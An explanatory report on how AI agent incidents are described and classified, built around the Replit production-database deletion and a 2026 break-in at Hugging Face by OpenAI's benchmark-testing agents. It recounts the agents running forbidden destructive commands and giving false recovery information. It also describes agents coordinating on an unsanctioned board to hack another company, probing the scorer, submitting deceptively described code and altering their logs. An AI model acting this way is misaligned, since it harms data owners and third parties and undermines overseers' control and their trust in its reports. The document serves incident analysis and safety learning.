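# Words and categories for reporting incidents caused by AI agents

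## What an agent incident report has to describe

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as files, accounts, code and websites, towards a goal that a user sets. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it, but an agent can delete a file, make a payment or log in to somebody else's computer before anyone notices. The report of what happened may come from the person who lost the data, the company that sells the agent, a journalist, the editor of an incident database or sometimes a regulator. These writers use different words and categories, and later readers have only their accounts to learn from.

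One of the best-known cases occurred in July 2025 on Replit, a browser-based platform where customers build software by describing it in ordinary language ("vibe coding"). Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about nine days building an app there with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the software, and a project file contained an instruction for the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On 18 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he reported that the agent had deleted his production database, which holds an app's live data.

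In its first message about the loss, the agent gave no cause. It said that "the database appears empty" and that "something happened" to clear the data, as quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025). Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent answered yes and listed its own violations. In a further message, quoted in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, it gave the command it had run and said it had "panicked". It also said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked.

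### Three wordings of one event

> *Anthropomorphic:* The agent panicked, ignored its orders, wiped the database and lied to cover its tracks.

Anthropomorphic wording attributes human mental states or character to the system. SFist's headline *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) comes close to this version. The anthropomorphic version reports a deletion and a false statement, both supported by evidence beyond the agent's own words. It also reports fear, disobedience and an intention to deceive, for which the public evidence is a chat transcript. It implies that the agent's character was at fault and omits that the agent had working access to live data.

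> *Mechanistic:* A language model output the text of a command. Replit's software ran the command, which deleted the records in a database used for both development and production. The model later output text stating that no rollback was available.

Mechanistic wording names only components, inputs, operations and outputs. An engineer with the logs could confirm or refute this version line by line. It implies an ordinary software fault. It omits the freeze, so a reader can't learn from it that the command went against a user's instruction, which was the reason for Lemkin's complaint.

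> *Functional:* The agent had a written instruction to change nothing without permission. It ran a command that altered the production database without asking, then gave the user false information about recovery.

Functional wording uses terms such as "goal", "belief" and "concealment" only for patterns of behaviour that evidence can confirm. In this version, the agent's action conflicts with its instruction, and the motive is left open. The wording implies that the instruction was among the model's inputs when it ran the command, which somebody would have to check. It omits the agent's access to production. The published screenshots do not show whether the command and its result were available to the model when it output that first message about "something". A functional account could also state that the agent concealed the deletion, but only if other records showed that they were available.

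The choice among these three versions first affects the report's accuracy. It may also affect whom readers blame, which experimenters have tested. None of the versions includes the size of the loss or the evidence that the command ran.

### Seven questions

A usable report keeps the following questions apart, because the answer to one does not settle the next.

1. *What did the system do?* The answer is an action on an object. The agent gave its command as `npm run db:push`, which Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, describes as a wrapper around instructions that delete and create tables. Writers often get the object wrong. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, has a codebase in the headline and a production database in the text. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for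 Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list among recent harms a system that deleted "all of a company's code", apparently the same event.

2. *Which system did it?* An agent is a model plus the software that carries out its commands, and the two can come from different companies. According to heise online, Replit's agent was apparently running Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, at the time. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists Replit as both developer and deployer and has no entry for Anthropic. Customers of other products built on the same model would want to know.

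3. *What could the system reach?* Lemkin's company gave its own account in SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent had direct access to production during development sessions, because a single database served for both. SaaStr had assumed there were two.

4. *What was it allowed to do?* The limit of an agent's permission is its authorisation boundary, and an instruction, a technical restriction or a law can set it. In Lemkin's project the instruction forbade changes while the technical access allowed them. Tianzhou, whose company sells database controls, calls the freeze a prompt and not a control; Lemkin, with nothing to sell, likewise concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a platform. The bare word "unauthorised" hides this, since it fits an agent that defeats a lock as well as one that disregards a sentence. The report should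 also identify the instruction. SaaStr connects Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters with the freeze, whereas The Register prints his remark about them directly after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with fictional people.

5. *What set the action off?* Possible triggers include a user's request, text planted by an attacker and an error message. The agent's explanation was that it saw empty query results and then ran the command. There is a gap in this. If the database was already empty, the command did not empty it, and if it was still full, something else made the queries come back with nothing. No published evidence closes the gap.

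6. *What harm followed?* Hackaday wrote that "everything was lost", and the machine-written entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still contains the phrase "permanent data loss". The data came back. The app was a demonstration that had not gone into commercial use. Even the usual figure for the cost is unsteady: heise online reports around 100 hours of lost work, while SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time that went into the project before the deletion.

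7. *What evidence supports each answer?* The deletion rests on more than the chat, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. His statement did not confirm the command or the trigger. For those, the public has what TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* carefully calls apparent screenshots of Lemkin's conversation.

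### Terms for events, conditions and consequences

People who collect such reports share a vocabulary but have not agreed on the meaning of its most basic word, *incident*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that they differ on whether harm must occur. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. The Replit deletion qualifies under both definitions if losing data for a day counts as harm to property.

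A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If Replit's software had refused the agent's command because the agent lacked write permission, the attempt would have been a near miss. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and use *hazard* only for a condition of the system that exists before any event. By their definition, the shared database was a hazard from the day Replit set it up, whether or not any customer ever lost a record. The OECD's definition also covers events, so a writer who calls something a hazard should state which definition they are using.

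*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares the Replit deletion with a case from June 2025, in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry codes the Copilot case as *demonstrated capability*. It reserves *realised harm* for events in which a real party suffered a consequence. Realised harm occurred in 5 of the registry's 285 records of research demonstrations and disclosed vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could exploit), and in 179 of its 202 records of attacks in the wild and safety failures without an attacker. A single percentage of realised harm for the whole collection therefore mostly reflects how many records of each kind the compilers gathered from public sources,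 rather than the risk of using an agent.

A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system fails, described apart from its cause and its harm. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, derived twelve failure modes from 695 documented incidents. One is the boundary violation, in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what its users understood they had delegated. A boundary violation can end in a lost database or in no harm at all, so a report needs a separate entry for *severity*, a rating of how bad the actual or potential consequences are. Severity also needs a stated scale. Lemkin asked the agent to rate its actions out of 100, and several news stories repeated its answer of 95 although nobody had defined what the points meant. The actual consequences were modest, but the potential ones were larger, since Lemkin thought the same deletion might have been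 much worse two to four weeks later, with paying customers.

A *taxonomy* is a set of defined categories, and a *schema* is the list of fields that a record must or may fill in. Kumar and colleagues' schema has a field for *causal role*, the part the AI played. Its taxonomy has four values: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or a tester merely drew the behaviour out. Good categories cannot make up for a missing field. If a form has no place for the agent's permissions, most reporters will leave them out, and nobody can reconstruct them years later from a headline.

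### Traces and later explanations

The best source for several of the seven answers is a *trace*, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls (its commands to other software), outputs and, where the operator keeps it, written reasoning. A full trace of Lemkin's session would show whether the queries came back empty before or after the `db:push` command, and whether the instruction to change nothing was among the model's inputs at that moment. It would not show why Replit let development sessions write to live data. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that investigators also preserve organisational records, such as approvals, documented safeguards and changes to the design.

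Lemkin's screenshots instead show text that the model produced afterwards, when he pressed it for an explanation. A language model composes each reply from the conversation so far. His question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the reply affirmed all three. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from the thread that Lemkin routinely pushed the agent until it admitted to making things up, and argues that this makes a model more likely to act like an incompetent assistant and make further errors. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a user reproached ChatGPT for having recommended, a month earlier, that a start-up hire a giraffe as its chief executive, and ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given. The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that such output has the linguistic form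 of an apology because it echoes what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt that a chatbot can apologise at all. These arguments and anecdotes establish that a model can output a confession to something that never happened, but not how often it does so.

A model's later account of an incident is another output, and an investigator has to check each claim in it. In the Replit case, Masad's statement confirmed the deletion, but the successful restore refuted the agent's claim about rollback. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. A server log could show whether the agent ran the command, but not whether it "panicked". The count of lost records, 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, also came from the agent, and Fortune (2025) printed rounded versions of both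 numbers as fact. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts, called its *chain of thought*, is closer to the event than an explanation given on request. But it is still text the model generated, and it may not fully reflect what caused the action.

### Who reads the reports

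A victim needs to know quickly whether the data can be recovered and who will pay. SaaStr wrote that the false statement about rollback nearly prevented the recovery, so that statement could have done the victim more harm than the deletion did.

Engineers need the mechanism broken into parts that they can fix separately. Replit addressed access by separating development from production. *Development and production*, a current Replit help page, describes a setup in which the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. For the freeze, Replit promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The false statement about rollback is harder to fix because SaaStr's account gives it two causes, "deception" under one heading and missing documentation under another. Masad favoured the missing documentation, and on 1 August Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult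 the company's help pages. That fix works if the model simply lacked the facts, but if it tends to output confident statements whenever it lacks facts, the help pages protect users only on the subjects they cover.

A regulator has to decide whether an event crosses a legal threshold and which company is responsible, often without needing to know the exact command. Insurers want to know how often incidents happen and what they cost. Wei and Heim list insurance pricing among the uses of incident data, but Kumar and colleagues warn that no one can calculate a failure rate from a catalogue of public disclosures, because it does not count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Most members of the public will read a headline and perhaps one paragraph, so they are likely to remember a mistaken phrase such as "permanent data loss".

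Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for safety learning, which helps others avoid a repeat, from reporting for accountability, which holds someone responsible. These purposes conflict because a company that expects a fine has a reason to withhold the agent's trace, which is what engineers elsewhere most need to see. Wei and Heim find that systems built for both purposes are rare. They suggest running separate systems, for example a voluntary channel for companies that want to share lessons and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

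## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, as different parties described it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved hundreds of agents and several organisations, unlike the Replit deletion, which involved one agent and one customer. By November, Hugging Face, OpenAI, a team of outside investigators and the state of California had each published an account. The accounts agree on most of the actions but differ on the cause, the agents' purpose and who was to blame.

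### From the test to the disclosures

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent passes if it uses that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's developers put the share at 30–40%, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August said that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

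The same technical report describes earlier signs of trouble. Since May, agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to a message board of this kind, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic put the store out of service. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

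On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the new store, and other agents found it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

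Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. In their written reasoning, however, they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Hundreds of agents instead worked on ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and some began searching for useful material at Hugging Face.

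On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. OpenAI counted 14 credentials, while the investigators counted two that worked. On 11 July agents made the company's production servers release files and later run commands, and about 700 agents joined in. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Dubach (2026), summarising the company's findings, writes that the agents reached five customer datasets, apparently related to benchmarks, and that the company found no unauthorised changes in software it had shipped.

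Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files those agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed those agents' connection to the break-in on 21 July.

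The start date depends on what counts as the attack. Fortune (2026) gives 9 July, the day an agent first asked the board for Hugging Face credentials. Agents first had working credentials on 10 July and first got into the production systems on 11 July. California's figure of roughly two and a half days fits only a start on 11 July.

### The terms each party chose

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before the source was known. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, and its technical report on the same day as the investigators' report. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief".

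| Account | Event | Actor | Cause | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | "intrusion", "attack" | "an autonomous AI agent system", "the attacker" | Two weaknesses in its own dataset processing | Unknown; reported to law enforcement |
| OpenAI, 21 July | "unprecedented cyber incident" | "a combination of OpenAI models" | Models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" | None named apart from the models |
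| OpenAI, 26 August | "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" | "automated agent collective" | Impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents | None named; OpenAI concedes that it missed early signals |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | "hacking incident", "attack" | "agents", "the collective" | Impossible tasks, a shared package store, very large numbers of agents | Outside the agreed scope |
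| California Attorney General, 16 November | "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" | OpenAI, through agents running on its experimental models | Testing models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" | OpenAI |

Hugging Face referred to an "attacker" and supposed that this was somebody using either a jailbroken hosted model, meaning one tricked out of its safety rules, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In fact, a developer was testing its own models with reduced safeguards. A database editor working from the disclosure of 16 July would reasonably have recorded a crime by an unknown person, and five days later would have had to change the entry to a testing accident.

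After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Wijk and colleagues use "malicious" to describe the action of an agent, which submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a false, harmless-looking description. Both uses can be correct, so a question on a form about whether an event was malicious has to specify whose conduct it covers.

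OpenAI also changed how it described the credentials. On 21 July it wrote that the models had used "stolen credentials", but from 28 July it wrote of "publicly exposed credentials". The later phrase is accurate for the user logins the agents started with, but not for the production credentials they later took from inside Hugging Face's servers. A summary that mentions only exposed credentials therefore makes the break-in sound smaller than it was.

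The accounts are similar on authorisation. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, wrote that the models had instructions to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The task instructions allowed only the one intended vulnerability in the one target program. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The message board is a less clear case. OpenAI had given the agents shared access to the package store so that they could install software, and the first board, in May, required no hacking. The agents used that access for a purpose nobody had approved, whereas they had no legitimate access at Hugging Face. As with the Replit freeze, the word "unauthorised" alone would cover both cases.

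The parties disagree most sharply over whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Bonta, who also rejects talk of "rogue" AI, calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own evidence casts doubt on its description. Agents had been improvising message boards for two months, and had increasingly probed systems outside their task during one of the training runs behind the main model. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its favour, OpenAI reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it added the instructions and software that its products use. That result gives reason to expect less of this behaviour from customers' agents, but OpenAI knowingly ran the July tests without those protections.

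Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He does not define "losing control" where he gives the figure, so readers cannot tell how many of those events resembled the Hugging Face break-in.

The parties also describe the discovery differently. OpenAI first said that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could refer to the attack on its own systems or the one on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later. In OpenAI's later chronology, its staff noticed the attack on OpenAI's systems on their own, but read about the one on Hugging Face in Hugging Face's announcement. They connected the two only after contacting Hugging Face.

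The labels become less reliable further from the evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) has "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach" in its headline, although Hugging Face had reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. The main model was for internal research only, so readers would wrongly conclude that the public could have been using it. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson calling the event "the Hugging Face incident", which names it after the victim.

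### A purpose that changed

OpenAI also attributed a purpose to the agents in its first statement, writing that the models had combined vulnerabilities "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues reported that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that grades the tasks.

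Part of the evidence for this correction is that the agents could produce the correct flags before they turned to Hugging Face, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They still needed a way past the check they expected the scorer to make, and much of the discussion on the board before the attack was about how to find one.

The rest of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of 11 July and had an AI analyst tag every reason each one gave. The tags included:

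- information about the scorer or access to it, for 97 agents;
- a solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts at such tasks, for 89;
- shared infrastructure or credentials, for 66;
- opportunistic exploration, for 44;
- helping other agents, for 21.

When the analyst had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier records for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent looking for records of earlier attempts might have wanted either an answer or a clue about the grading. The correction is therefore fairly secure about the group as a whole, but the percentages are rough and describe only agents that joined in a single hour.

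In its technical report, which came out the same day and drew on the investigation, OpenAI still gave the earlier explanation of the agents' purpose, writing that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In a short post the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that, among the agents' reasons, "the most common was to learn how the ExploitGym scorer works". Greenblatt did not mention in the post that an AI analyst had assigned the reasons or that nobody had checked them closely.

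A database with one field for the agent's goal would have recorded "obtain benchmark answers" in July. Whether an editor corrected the entry in August would depend on which of the two reports they read. OpenAI's broad term "reward hacking", which means that a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score, fits both purposes. A narrower scheme that separates stealing answers from tampering with the grader would now have the incident in the wrong category. The distinction affects which defenses a developer chooses, since locking up the answer keys addresses theft, while protecting the grader and removing impossible tasks address tampering.

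Hugging Face's loss was the same under either description, so the entry for the action could remain unchanged when the recorded purpose changed. The purpose field needs its own date, source and kind of evidence, and it should accept several values because the 700 agents did not all have the same motive.

Editors of incident databases could also count these events differently. OpenAI treats the attack on its own systems as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, but the agents involved on 19 July, which ran on a different internal model, reused material that earlier agents had left behind. One editor might record a single campaign from May to July, while another might record two or three incidents with different victims.

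### What the investigation can support

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers and worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are traces that include the agents' written reasoning.

At first OpenAI gave the investigators a much smaller set of about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, and the investigators traced 93 of a new random sample of 100 messages to the exact action. They estimate that they ended up with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some findings still rest on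 early, small samples. For example, the statement that agents knew the attack was outside their task is based on 10 to 30 transcripts, plus quotations. This is good evidence that some agents wrote this, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 700 did.

OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. They could not examine the notes from May, the training that produced the behaviour or the 19 July attack on OpenAI's systems. Their report does not support claims that such behaviour was new, rare or typical. It also does not show that agents never managed to rewrite their past records, because the agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems after the period ended.

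The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the breach. At OpenAI's request, they included whether the benchmark had contributed, and the investigators concluded that its impossible tasks had. Because of this choice of questions, a reader who relies on this report alone will see the benchmark listed as a cause but no failed safeguard.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators paraphrased others, and several paraphrases have "[Excitement]" in place of what the agent wrote. These redactions weaken claims about where the behaviour came from and rule out close study of the agents' language. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.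 They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their findings, but readers should be careful about drawing conclusions from the report's tone.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI locked this model away after the incident, and the investigators never had access to it. They therefore could not rerun a task with a solvable target, or without a message board, to see whether the behaviour disappeared, which weakens every causal claim about the behaviour. The best evidence that impossible tasks mattered is an association: OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22% that no model had solved.

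In at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%), agents had altered the record of a command or its result. All the alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their first search for deception had missed them, and more skilful alterations would be harder to detect. This makes any account of what one agent did at a particular moment less reliable, as well as any statement that a search found nothing. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors read a different record.

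### When an AI system writes the analysis

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens (word fragments) each, so the investigators used agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

Wijk and colleagues' clearest example of what went wrong is the harmful change to Hugging Face's code. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit it, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had approval from the message board, meaning the other agents taking part. The investigators found that the model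 would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. They saw no outright lie, but doubt they would have caught one. In more ordinary errors, one analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

The investigators suspect that the AI summaries understated deception and overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The claim most in doubt is that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. It is based on a search that found little, and the model that did the search was likely to miss or excuse deception. The motive percentages have the same weakness.

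The headline figure of 1,200 agents is also better supported than the figure of 700 attackers. It can be checked against a plain text search for the board's location, which matched 1,196 transcripts. The figure of 700 comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification, and the category included agents that had only looked for exposed Hugging Face credentials. "About 700 agents took part in or prepared the attack, according to an AI classifier" would be more accurate than the usual wording.

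Hugging Face also used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because commercial models refused to process the attack data. The company wrote that this helped it to "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". Calling activity a decoy implies that it was meant to mislead the defenders, but Hugging Face gave no example. Hundreds of agents repeating one another's failed attempts could leave a similar trail without any plan to distract anyone. Copying the word "decoy" into an incident database would therefore record an intention for which the disclosure offers no evidence.

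## How general AI incident databases classify agent events

An editor who files the Hugging Face break-in has to decide how many incidents to record, whose conduct to classify and what to do with facts that fit no field. The answers depend on which collection the editor is working for. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an open repository. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative runs the AI Incident Tracker. All four cover every kind of AI, so they list agent events alongside deepfake scams and self-driving accidents.

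| Collection | Unit counted | Source of entries | Who or what assigns the codes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident, with one or more reports attached | Public submissions, mostly of press reports | Human editors; outside groups for the optional taxonomies | 1,505 records on 17 June 2026 |
| AIAAIC | An incident or an issue | Media reports and public submissions | AIAAIC | 2,249 records on 17 June 2026 |
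| OECD monitor | An event, meaning a cluster of news articles | A commercial news feed | Language models | About 19,027 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | An AIID incident | AIID | A language-model pipeline | 1,600 incidents |

The AIID and AIAAIC figures come from a snapshot that Wang and colleagues took for their study of failure modes. AIID has grown since. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), it added 148 incident numbers from May to July, ending at 1618, and by mid-November the newest entry on its front page was number 1828. Adding the four databases' sizes together would not give a meaningful total, because the MIT tracker recodes AIID's incidents and the OECD's total includes events in which no harm occurred.

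### Incidents, issues and variants in AIID

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Because the harm need only be "alleged" and the AI system "implicated", editors can file an event before anyone has proved what happened or whether the AI caused it. An *issue* is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". McGregor and colleagues proposed this second category because reports that did not meet the definition of an incident were piling up in the review queue. At least nine of these reports were about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, and none identified a particular person whom the system had mistaken for another. Replit's shared database could likewise have been classified as an issue before July 2025.

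The same proposal introduced the *variant*, an incident that involves the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database. Editors can use variants to avoid indexing thousands of similar chatbot errors separately, but this makes the number of incidents a poor guide to how often such events happen. If Replit's agent had deleted ten more customers' databases in the same way, an editor could have filed all ten as variants of the first.

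Editors also combine events in other ways. AIID filed three events from late October 2026 under one number, Incident 1828, based on a report by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating had tried to exploit Epoch's website and had impersonated staff. Epoch named no model or developer because it had not verified which were involved, so an editor who relies on its report can't identify the developer.

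*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists seven fields in the core incident record: number, title, description, date, alleged deployer, alleged developer and alleged harmed parties. Most of what matters about an agent therefore ends up in the description. For example, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page lists Incident 1671, in which an OpenAI coding agent running in a high-autonomy mode reportedly deleted most files in an investor's home directory during a cleanup. The autonomy setting appears in the summary, so counting incidents by field would miss it.

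AIID also hosts optional taxonomies, for which their contributors are responsible. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The most detailed, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, has 70 criteria. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), 214 incidents had CSET codes at that time. Agarwal and Nene report that the database held 759 incidents in September 2024, so the codes covered a little over a quarter of it.

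CSET's definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue, which has a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* also describes three levels of autonomy at the time of the incident:

- Level 1: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.
- Level 2: a person watches and can override the system in real time.
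- Level 3: the system makes suggestions and a person decides whether to act on them.

An agent can be hard to place on this scale. Lemkin was in a live conversation with Replit's agent, which suggests level 2, but he learned of the deletion only afterwards, which suggests level 1. CSET also has fields for whether an event was a developer's test and whether the conditions were controlled. OpenAI's July test was meant to be controlled, but the harm happened on another company's production servers. Entering "yes" for controlled conditions would be misleading, because CSET describes controlled tests as less likely to expose anyone to harm.

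The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, its main fields are the system's goal, its technology and its technical failure. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the evidence is a news story. In the Replit case, for example, an annotator could record a language model as the known technology and mark the technical failure as potential. "Goal" means the purpose for which somebody deployed the system, such as face recognition, not the task a user gave an agent or the restrictions that came with it.

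### AIAAIC and the overlap with AIID

According to the definition Sidhu and colleagues quote, an AIAAIC incident is any sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that has become public and caused, or could have caused, harm. AIAAIC therefore includes near misses, as AIID does, but it also collects controversies. Agarwal and Nene counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in the database as of September 2024.

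Its record is longer than AIID's core record. It has fields for country, sector, developer, deployer, system name, technology, purpose, issues, the system's transparency and the media story that triggered the entry. In 2024 it also had harm fields, which only paying members could see. The system name is particularly useful for finding agents. Wang and colleagues extracted more than 400 product names from that field and judged 98 of them to be agents.

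Agarwal and Nene criticise both databases for lacking fields for severity and root cause. This is fair for the core records, but their comparison leaves out AIID's optional taxonomies, one of which, GMF, covers causes. They also argue that AIAAIC includes events that are not AI incidents, such as smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Their example of a lawsuit over copyrighted training material is weaker, because the OECD's explanation of its definition lists copyright infringement during training as a possible harm.

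Although the two databases draw on similar public material, Wang and colleagues found little overlap in their agent events. They compared entries with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from AIID. Only six incidents appeared in both, or 20% of the 30 different incidents. The sample is small, and a title search may miss an event that one editor filed under "agent" and another under a product's name. The result still gives good reason not to treat either database as complete.

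Finding agent events within a single database is also difficult. Wang and colleagues searched by product name, "agentic" tag and words in titles. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search did not return and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, compared with the 695 it found. They also defined agents broadly, and coded 65% of the 695 incidents as low autonomy, a category that includes conversations with chatbots. A count of "agent incidents" from these databases is therefore hard to interpret without the definition and search method used to produce it.

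### The OECD's definitions and reporting framework

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) separate actual from potential harm. For an event to be an AI *incident*, it must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
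- harm to property, communities or the environment.

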